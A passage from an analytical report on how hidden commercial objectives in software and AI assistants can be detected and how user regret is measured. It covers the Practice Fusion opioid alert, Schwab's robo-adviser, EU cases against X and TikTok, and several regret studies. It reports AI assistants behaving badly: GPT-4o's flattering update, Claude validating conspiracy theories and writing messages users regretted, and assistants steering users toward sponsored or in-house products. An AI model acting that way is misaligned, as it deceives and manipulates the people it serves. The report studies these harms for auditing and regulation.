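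The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, covers one alert from the sales pitch to its removal. A maker of extended-release opioids worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that an alert about pain would bring the drugmaker 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. The companies had earlier discussed an alert to help doctors screen patients for opioid abuse risk, but didn't pursue it. The drugmaker agreed to pay $959,700 for the pain alert and related analysis.

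In the contract, the two companies said the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage doctors to prescribe the drugmaker's products. But notes from their first planning call defined success as increased prescriptions. A Practice Fusion employee had also told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client separately. An inspector who had seen only the contract would have been wrong about the project's objective.

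The software first prompted doctors to record a pain score. For patients with repeated high scores or chronic pain, it then suggested more detailed questions and a follow-up plan. The menu for the plan listed nine options in alphabetical order. They ranged from topical treatments to surgery and included opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids. The menu left out the advice in federal guidelines published that spring, which advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they did start a patient on opioids, to begin with immediate-release ones.

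A careful doctor might have noticed the missing advice, but an alphabetical list of treatments looks neutral. The emails make it hard to believe that the omission was an oversight. In January 2016, the drugmaker's director of online marketing asked for a box that doctors could tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Five days later, the Practice Fusion employee responsible for the account replied with a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. The company's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.

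The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. This comparison doesn't measure how much the alert steered providers, because the alert appeared for patients with pain, and providers who see many such patients probably prescribe more opioids anyway. The records are much better evidence of the alert's purpose than of the size of its effect.

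In December 2016, one of the drugmaker's lawyers expressed reservations about the programme and considered pausing it. The Practice Fusion employee who had earned a commission on the deal gathered the documents for the legal review, and those documents didn't explain the commercial objective. The programme continued for more than two years.

Practice Fusion didn't report itself. According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company repeatedly told investigators that it had found nothing troubling, and tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018, prosecutors told the company that they didn't consider it to be cooperating, and soon afterwards they began to conduct part of the investigation covertly. The company started to cooperate only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

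In a settlement made public in January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million and to publish the documents behind the case on a website. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) cites a Reuters report identifying the unnamed drugmaker as Purdue Pharma. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion admitted to the opioid scheme, but claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts remain allegations.

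The pain alert had a concealed commercial objective from its first day, so an auditor who compared its behaviour in 2016 and 2018 could have found no change.

### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

A robo-adviser is software that chooses and manages a client's investments. The brokerage Charles Schwab advertised its version as having no advisory or hidden fees. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their money stayed in cash, and that the software would seek optimal returns.

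The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, reported in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that Schwab's own data showed that holding cash in robo-adviser portfolios would earn clients less money for the same risk under most market conditions. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC's head of enforcement said that Schwab really set the amount of cash according to how much money it wanted to make.

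Suppose, using invented figures, that a client has $100,000 and the software keeps $10,000 of it in cash at 0.5% interest. If another portfolio with the same overall risk would have earned 3% on that $10,000, the client loses $250 a year. If the bank lends the money at 2.5%, it earns $200 after paying the client's interest. This example shows why the SEC treated the cash as a hidden cost. A client would have noticed an annual fee of $250 more easily than a return that was a quarter of a percentage point lower.

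Any client could look up how much cash the software held, but not why it held that much. An outside analyst could have criticised the allocation as too cautious, but couldn't have told from the portfolios whether Schwab had made a poor investment judgement or had put its own revenue first. The company's internal analyses showed that its practice didn't match its explanation.

The SEC's charges covered statements made between March 2015 and November 2018, and the agency's examinations of Schwab's companies contributed to the investigation. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million. Unlike Practice Fusion, they neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the evidence about their objective is the SEC's conclusion.

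Schwab was charged with failing to disclose how it set the cash level, so it could keep earning money this way if it told people. In the disclosures in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, Charles Schwab urges customers to understand the role of cash and how the company earns income from it. Disclosure lets a client choose another adviser, but it doesn't bring the software's objective any closer to the client's.

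### How long each case took

| | Began | Ended | Public explanation | Time from start to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Practice Fusion's pain alert | July 2016 | Spring 2019 | January 2020 | 3 years 6 months |
| Schwab's statements about cash | March 2015 | November 2018 | June 2022 | 7 years 3 months |

Users could see the flattery in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to keep a model that was embarrassing it. Practice Fusion and Schwab were earning money from arrangements that looked normal on the screen. This may explain why the paid objectives took longer to come out, but three cases can't establish a rule, and the table leaves out any objectives that nobody has discovered.

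### What EU law makes platforms disclose

In the American cases, investigators used laws against kickbacks and against deceiving investors. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to recommender systems directly. Online platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders, meaning the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also tell users about significant changes to the terms. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user, which gives outsiders a second feed for comparison.

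But the platforms don't have to publish the numerical weights. A video site could truthfully write that it ranks videos by expected viewing time and users' stated interests, then double the weight on viewing time without changing that description. The duty works better against an objective the company has left out, such as profit per item, if that objective is among the most important criteria.

Researchers can also apply for data. A national regulator vets them, and their project has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. The most useful data for studying steering would be what the platform recommended to each user and what it would have recommended under another version of its system. Researchers have to know enough about the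 platform's records to ask for this data.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has stronger powers. It can demand internal documents and order a platform to preserve them. It can also conduct interviews and inspections and impose interim measures, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

### The Commission's case against X

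The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over the risks of its recommender. EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act* reports that on 17 January 2025 the Commission gave X until 15 February to hand over internal documentation on its recommender and any recent changes. X also had to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms from the day of the order to the end of 2025, though this period could end sooner, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. Armangau (2025) wrote in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that the Commission was also examining the prominence given to certain accounts.

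Outside researchers could date X's 2024 engagement jump but not explain it. An order to preserve records addresses that problem, but this one came six months after the jump and applied only to future changes. Whether the separate request for "recent changes" reached back to July 2024 would depend on how the Commission and X interpreted it.

In January 2026, the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok, the AI assistant built into X, and extended its older investigation into the recommender (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension includes X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*).

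The Commission had already decided another part of the 2023 case. IT-Online reports that in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers. On 15 July 2026, it accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The remedies could eventually make outside research on X easier, but they don't settle whether X's recommender complies with the law.

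The recommender case appears to have still been open in early December 2026, almost three years after it began. The list of DSA penalties in inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* includes only the €120 million fine against X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, also treats the Grok investigation as unfinished. She found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a potential risk, which shows how much a company can leave out when it decides what its own report covers.

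Even a final decision might not reveal whether anyone boosted Elon Musk's posts, the question that interests researchers most. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender, and it could find that X failed to do so without settling that question. It could also learn the answer from internal documents and keep them confidential.

The Commission went further with TikTok in November 2026, when it issued a preliminary finding that accused the company's recommender of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar content (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' stated wishes to see less of something. That is a claim about the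 algorithm's objective, and one suggested remedy is to stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* quotes TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort how the platform works.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI. To establish a breach, a regulator has to show that

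- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these techniques had the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore made a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The third condition is a legal version of the baseline problem. A randomised experiment like Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study would be good evidence that it is met. The steering in that experiment would probably not meet the fourth condition, because choosing the wrong novel is not a significant harm. There would be a much stronger case against an assistant that steered people into unsuitable loans.

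The law covers effects as well as aims, so the regulator doesn't need a document that proves intent. Internal records would still help, especially with the first condition. A company could defend a one-sided product description as clumsy writing, but it would struggle to defend an instruction to conceal the persuasion. The Act's preamble excludes common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising, which leaves open whether the Act covers ordinary sponsored recommendations.

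These conditions exclude much excessive steering from the ban. If an assistant sends thousands of shoppers to slightly worse headphones, the total loss may be large even though no individual suffers significant harm. Regulators would have to use consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices more broadly.

### Published code and its limits

Companies can also disclose information without being ordered to. X has released parts of its ranking code, which show the stages a post goes through and the kinds of signal that can affect its rank. But Bekavac and Mayer's audit found that X left out many of the models, lists and settings that determine the result.

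A code release could still expose an objective the company had denied having, if an engineer had written it into the code. But code is better evidence of a system's capabilities than of its actual behavior. Published code would be more useful with a dated history of every setting in the running system and a way for an independent inspector to confirm that the published version is the one in use.

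The switch to Grok makes the code less informative. In an older recommender, an engineer might write a rule to promote a certain type of post, and someone reading the code could find it. A language model learns how to rank posts from data, and what it learns is spread over billions of numbers. Determining its objective requires the training rewards, the written instructions and the records of which version the company chose to release.

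### Promises that advertising doesn't influence answers

OpenAI has promised that the labelled ads in ChatGPT don't influence its answers, and Anthropic has promised to keep ads and unsolicited product placements out of Claude. Labels alone wouldn't prove OpenAI's claim, and in the bookshop experiment they had little effect on what people chose.

An outsider could test the narrowest meaning of OpenAI's promise by buying ads. Suppose a researcher works with the makers of 40 similar products, picks 20 at random and advertises only those. The researcher uses new accounts to ask the assistant the same shopping questions before and during the campaign, and records how often it recommends each product. If the advertised products rise from 20% to 26% of recommendations and the others don't rise, advertising has probably influenced the answers.

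The experiment has to be large to support the promise. By the calculation in the previous section, reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 queries in each period, so a small test could miss a profitable bias. The researcher would also miss a private deal with one large advertiser, or influence that the company applies only to certain users.

Advertising could also influence answers without favouring any advertiser. An assistant might learn to bring up shopping more often because conversations about shopping contain more places for ads. Comparing 20 advertised products with 20 others would not reveal this. Researchers could test for it by randomly assigning users to versions with and without ads and comparing how often the answers bring up things to buy, but normally only the company can run that experiment.

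Internal evidence would be more direct. An inspector would want the dated versions of the assistant's written instructions, the reward signals and their weights, and records of any data passed from the advertising system to the model. The inspector should also see how the company chose which model to release. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update largely because trial users liked it. If a company tested two models and launched the one that earned more from ads, revenue would influence the answers even if no advertiser paid for a recommendation and no reward signal included revenue.

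An ad in Claude would be visible, so that part of Anthropic's promise looks easier to check. Proving a paid placement inside an answer would require evidence of the payment, because the placement would look like any other product mention. The promise also doesn't cover every commercial interest. In Parikh's comparison of AI assistants, Anthropic's models overwhelmingly recommended Claude, and a company can benefit from such an answer without selling advertising.

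Promises are still useful because regulators can compare specific claims with the records. The SEC could charge Schwab's companies because they had told clients how the software set the cash level. Without that explanation, the SEC would have needed a different argument.

### Why companies don't announce every change

OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. The company has since promised to announce even updates that seem subtle, and to list their known limitations. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments, so a full account would be long and most users wouldn't read it. If a company misjudges which changes matter, it will also highlight the wrong ones.

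Companies also have reason to fear that competitors could copy a detailed description of a ranking system, or that spammers could use it to push their own posts up the feed. These are good reasons to keep exact weights private, but much weaker reasons to hide that a system has begun to favour profitable products, since a spammer gains little from knowing that. In an emergency, a company may also need to act before it can explain, as Meta arguably did when it changed Facebook's feed around the 2020 election, but it can publish the dates and purposes of the changes afterwards.

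A company can meet most of these objections by keeping a private, dated log of what it changed, why, and who approved it, and showing the log to a regulator on request. The Commission's January 2025 order to X was an attempt to preserve at least the raw material for such a log. Practice Fusion's contract shows that the stated reason for a change can be false, so an inspector would also need the emails and financial forecasts from the time.

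## Whether users regret it, from surveys, diaries and conversation logs

An inspector with access to all of a company's emails and reward settings could establish what the company wanted its system to do, but would still have to ask users whether they regret what they did as a result. Researchers have asked people about their social media use soon after it happened, asked them to react to imaginary decisions, and searched conversation logs for signs of regret. These methods can show when people feel regret, but it is much harder to show that a system's steering caused it.

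### Reviewing the day's screenshots

Guo and colleagues followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week each in summer 2024. A study app on their phones selected some of the periods when the screen was on. Each time participants opened an app during one of these periods, they saw the question "why are you here" with answers such as communicating, getting information, browsing social media or having no specific goal. The study app then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 pm, participants looked through the day's screenshots and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they felt regret about each session.

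Across 3,946 sessions, participants felt the most regret when they had opened an app without a goal, and the next most when they had meant to browse social media. The researchers used GPT-4o to label what participants were doing in 34,313 screenshots from Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat and TikTok. On a test sample, its labels agreed with those of two researchers about 80% of the time. Sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or on comments drew the most regret, while messaging and searching drew the least. Viewing posts from accounts that participants followed fell in between. One participant called the recommended posts "random" and regretted them more than posts from people they knew.

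The researchers also expected people to feel regret when an app distracted them from what they had come to do. They tested this using sessions that participants began in order to communicate with someone.

| Session | Number | Average regret (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to communicate and did nothing else | 46 | 2.87 |
| Meant to communicate but also did something else | 90 | 3.02 |
| Meant to browse social media | 181 | 3.95 |

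Getting sidetracked raised regret by only 0.15 points. People who had set out to browse felt much more regret than people who had ended up browsing without planning to. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone who has messaged a friend as planned may be satisfied with the session even after some browsing.

They also report that in sessions where people meant to communicate, they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time. This figure is a share of screenshots, and it includes advertisements, notifications and blank screens. Recommended posts, followed accounts and comments together made up 41% of the screenshots in these sessions. Of the 136 sessions, 90 (66%) included something other than messaging, but a single screenshot was enough for a session to count.

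The study can't show that recommendations caused the regret. Someone who opens TikTok to put off an unpleasant task may regret the session whatever TikTok shows. The researchers partly dealt with this by accounting for people's stated intentions and the length of each session, and recommended content still predicted regret. But accounting for length could hide some of the harm, because recommendations may lead to regret partly by keeping people in the app longer.

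Guo and colleagues also describe users being "gradually funneled" into recommended content on Instagram. Sessions tended to start with messages and content from followed accounts, then shift toward recommendations after about a minute. Some of that shift may occur because people who came only to answer a message have usually closed the app by then, leaving mostly people who stayed to browse.

The 17 participants were an unusual group. They agreed to let software take screenshots of their phones for a week for $200, and ten of them had professional or doctoral degrees. They could delete any session before the researchers saw it, which may have removed some of the most embarrassing ones. Being asked "why are you here" several times a day may also have made them use their phones more deliberately, and reviewing the evidence every evening may have made them judge themselves more harshly.

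### Staying longer than intended

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 people about regret immediately after they left a social media app instead of waiting until the evening. Participants also wore an $80 smartwatch that recorded their heart rate, movement and skin temperature. Over a week, they rated 1,445 sessions, half of which lasted less than 90 seconds.

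After each session, participants said how much they regretted it and whether they had spent more or less time than intended. Regret correlated more strongly with staying longer than intended (0.48) than with the actual length of the session (0.20). When the researchers put both into one model, the estimated effect of length halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, while the effect of overstaying barely changed. They conclude that people regret losing control of their time more than spending it.

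This is plausible, but participants answered both questions at the same time. Someone who feels bad about watching videos may decide afterwards that they stayed too long, even if they hadn't planned how long to watch. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about people's purpose beforehand, but they didn't ask how long people planned to stay. A stronger test would be to ask people for their planned time at the start and compare it with the time measured by their phone.

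Regret was about 0.3 points higher for sessions between midnight and 10 am, even after accounting for their length, perhaps because those sessions competed with sleep. The paper's abstract also reports higher regret after people had been using work apps, but that estimate was 0.18 points, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.42, so there may have been no difference.

Interviews with 16 of the participants suggest that similar regret ratings can have different causes. One participant felt most regret when using social media to avoid a task at work. Another had opened an app to look up something important and got caught up in the short videos that appeared first. The app's design probably mattered more in the second case, but a regret score of 6 would not distinguish between the two.

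Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict, before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. They gave a model one session of each kind and measured how often it ranked the more regretted one higher. Using phone records, it did so about 73% of the time for people whose other sessions it had trained on, and 74% with data from the watch added. For people it hadn't trained on, the figures were 54% and 56%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

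Even the 73% may be too high. The researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model was often trained and tested on sessions from the same day. Its most useful input was how much the person had used their phone the day before, which is the same for every session in a day and so can identify the day. The model could therefore have learned which days went badly without being able to predict how a new day would go.

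This sample was also narrow. Most participants were undergraduates at one university, and all had to use social media daily and be willing to wear a watch and answer frequent surveys. One person supplied about 17% of the sessions. People may have skipped the survey after the sessions they felt worst about.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A person who takes an assistant's advice has an excuse if things go wrong, which might reduce regret. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska tested how people react to advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert. They recruited 366 people through social media and kept 212 after removing those who didn't finish, answered too quickly or slowly, or failed a check on their answers.

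Each participant imagined buying plane tickets, a winter jacket and shares, and every story ended badly. In the ticket story, the adviser said to wait, and the buyer either waited and saw the price rise or ignored the advice and saw it fall. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of adviser and to stories in which the buyer either always followed the advice or always rejected it.

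| | Followed bad advice | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, AI adviser (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Regret, human adviser | 3.96 | 4.07 |
| Would use the AI again (1 to 5) | 1.86 | 3.56 |
| Would use the human again | 2.04 | 3.95 |

People expected about as much regret with an AI adviser as with a human one. The overall pattern in the four regret scores was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the difference between AI and human was not significant in either column.

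If advice worked as an excuse, people who followed it should have felt less regret than people who ignored it. Averaged over both advisers, the two groups' regret scores were almost identical, at about 4.0. This is some evidence that advice doesn't work as an excuse, but the advice was always wrong when people followed it and always right when they ignored it, and ignoring good advice may itself cause regret. Separating that regret from any effect of having an excuse would require stories in which people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

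The regret score was also a weak measure. It averaged two statements, one about wishing for a different choice and one about feeling responsible, but participants' answers to the two were often only weakly related. The study's regret and disappointment scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on a standard measure of consistency that runs up to 1, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. With scores this noisy, a real difference between AI and human advisers could easily go undetected.

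Participants were far less willing to reuse an adviser whose bad advice they had followed, even though their regret was no higher. Companies often treat returning customers as satisfied, and these answers suggest that people do turn away from an adviser who has visibly failed them. But participants learned from the stories exactly how the advice had turned out, whereas a shopper whom an assistant has steered to slightly worse headphones usually never finds out. The advisers were also just mistaken and had no stake in the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when they learn that an adviser had a hidden motive.

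### A search through 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm and regret in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it moves the user toward false beliefs, value judgements that aren't truly the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. They chose these three effects because each can lead people to do things they might later regret.

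One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is degraded scrub. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but have the assistant write her public comment and then submit it even though it doesn't reflect her position.

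A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm, rating it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
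| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

This overlaps with steering but is much broader, because the definition doesn't require the assistant to push in any particular direction. In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for validation, moral verdicts or a script to follow. The researchers also had no baseline for what users would have believed or done without the assistant. For example, someone who sends a hurtful message written by Claude might have written a worse one alone.

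The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the harm had occurred. To protect privacy, the researchers then had models group similar conversations and summarize each group, so the users' words in the paper are illustrations rather than exact quotations.

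Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". In a separate check, the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe categories, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two occurred in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. The researchers calculate that, at the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

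The potential for harm varied widely by topic, which the overall averages don't show. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An auditor who tested an assistant mainly on programming questions would miss most of the potential harm.

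### Regret in the transcripts

Sharma and colleagues found that about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) contained evidence that users had acted on distorted beliefs. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Most of these users still believed the theories and expressed no regret.

Distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many came back upset, saying the message hadn't sounded like them or they should have trusted their intuition.

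These figures can't be used to conclude that people regret AI-written messages more often than they regret acting on false beliefs, because the researchers identified the two kinds of case differently. They used expressions of regret as one of the signs that a distorted action had occurred, while for beliefs they looked for actions based on a false understanding. Someone who sent a message and was happy with it would normally not have been counted among the distorted actions. The 0.018% therefore isn't the share of senders who felt regret, and the paper doesn't report how many people sent Claude's messages without complaint.

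Users' ratings were a poor indicator of potential harm. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for harm of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs were also rated above average. Those in which users had taken distorted actions were rated well below average, presumably because many of these users had already expressed regret.

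People choose whether to rate a conversation, so this sample may not represent ordinary users. The researchers also couldn't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Even so, if people generally noticed and disliked this kind of influence, their ratings should have been lower. OpenAI found with GPT-4o that training on such approval can make the problem worse.

Potential for harm also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, rising sharply around June. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the increase continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. As with the break in view counts for Musk's posts on X, the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

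Two of the paper's four authors, including the one who led the project, worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and Claude models rated the conversations. Outsiders can't check the results because they don't have the conversations. The findings aren't flattering to Anthropic, which makes deliberate concealment less likely, but the company chose what to count and what to publish. The researchers released their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own assistants.

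### Regret that never reaches the log

A conversation's log can record regret only if the user feels it and tells the assistant before the conversation ends. Someone who sends a breakup message and regrets it a month later has no reason to reopen the old chat. If she mentions the regret in a new chat, an analysis that examines each conversation separately won't connect the two.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 people come to regret something an assistant led them to do. If 30% realise it while the conversation is still open, 20% of those say so, and the software recognises 90% of their statements, the log will show

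1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 54

so the true number would be almost 19 times as high. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. To do so, a company would have to contact a random sample of users weeks later, with their consent, and compare their answers with what they said in the chat.

For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound on how often such harm occurs. The figures are a lower bound only if the software missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, and when cases are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the software wrongly found a distorted action in 1 in every 10,000 conversations, 150 of the 270 cases it reported would be false.

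### The regret gap

None of these studies compares the regret of people whom a system steered with the regret of similar people who received neutral help. Without that comparison, even a high regret rate says little about steering, since people regret many choices they make on their own. A researcher could randomly assign people to the two versions, ask everyone about regret later, and calculate

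regret gap at time t = P(regret at t | steered) − P(regret at t | neutral help)

An invented example with an assistant that promotes headphones shows why the delay matters.

| | Same day | After a week | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered shoppers who feel regret | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Comparison shoppers who feel regret | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Regret gap | 2 points | 8 points | 12 points |

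A researcher who asked about regret only at checkout would find almost none, because nobody has worn the headphones long enough to find them uncomfortable. Regret can also fade over time. Guo and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Gilovich and Medvec, who found that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Annoyance about an impulsive purchase could therefore pass within weeks, while regret about an opportunity that an assistant talked someone out of could grow.

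Reliably detecting the 8-point gap takes about 290 people per group, and detecting the 2-point gap takes about 3,200 per group, by the formula used earlier for brand recommendations.

The researcher has to question everyone, including people who bought nothing. If a persuasive assistant gets hesitant shoppers to buy, comparing only the buyers would mix the effect of steering with differences between the people in the two groups. The gap will also look smaller than it is if the shoppers angriest with the assistant ignore the three-month survey.

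The regret gap also averages over people whose choices the steering didn't change. Suppose the assistant changed the choices of 34 in every 100 shoppers, which is about how much sponsored choices increased in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop. If all the extra regret came from those shoppers, an 8-point gap overall would mean that steering raised their chance of regret by 8 / 0.34, or about 24 points. But some of the extra regret may have come from other shoppers, since someone who would have bought the same pair anyway could still regret letting a chatbot pressure her.

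For social media, researchers could compare each person with herself, since Ahmed and colleagues found that about 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person rather than between people. They describe SwitchTube, an experimental app that lets people hide or show YouTube's recommendations. A researcher could randomly choose which days each participant sees recommendations and compare her regret on the two kinds of day. However, this would miss lasting effects, because someone who found a channel through recommendations on Monday may still watch it on Tuesday when they are hidden. People on X similarly kept following accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

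### What can distort the answer

People judge past decisions using what they have learned since. If a shopper's headphones break after a month, she may feel she should have seen it coming, even though nothing in the reviews suggested it. Hindsight can also make a bad decision look good. If an assistant pushes someone into a risky investment and the price happens to rise, they may be grateful.

Bad luck affects both groups, so it mostly cancels out in a large random sample. If the promoted products fail more often, the additional regret is a real consequence of the steering. Luck is a bigger problem for surveys without a comparison group. In Stachowicz and Idzikowska's stories, where every decision turned out badly, average regret was around 4 out of 5 regardless of who had given the advice.

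Self-justification usually lowers regret. People like to think they chose well, and a persuasive assistant gives them reasons to believe it. The steered group has heard more of these reasons, so comparing it with a control group doesn't remove the bias, and the measured gap in regret will probably be too small. A researcher can reduce the problem by asking people before they shop what they want from the product and how much they plan to spend, then checking the purchase against those answers. But people can have good reasons to change their minds, so a mismatch isn't proof of harm.

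Not knowing about the steering lowers regret in the steered group too, as with Li's first shopper. Telling her about it removes that effect but may bias her answer the other way, because she may say she regrets the purchase when she is really angry about the deception. The people who gave up their books after the bookshop debriefing may also have done so out of anger rather than regret.

To separate these reactions, a researcher could randomly split the steered and the unsteered shoppers each into four groups before the final survey. One group would see a full comparison of the products, another would learn whether the assistant had a stake in the sale, a third would get both and a fourth neither. If the comparison alone raises regret among steered shoppers, they probably wish they had bought different headphones. If only learning about the assistant's stake raises it, they may regret having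 trusted the assistant, even if they would buy the same pair again.
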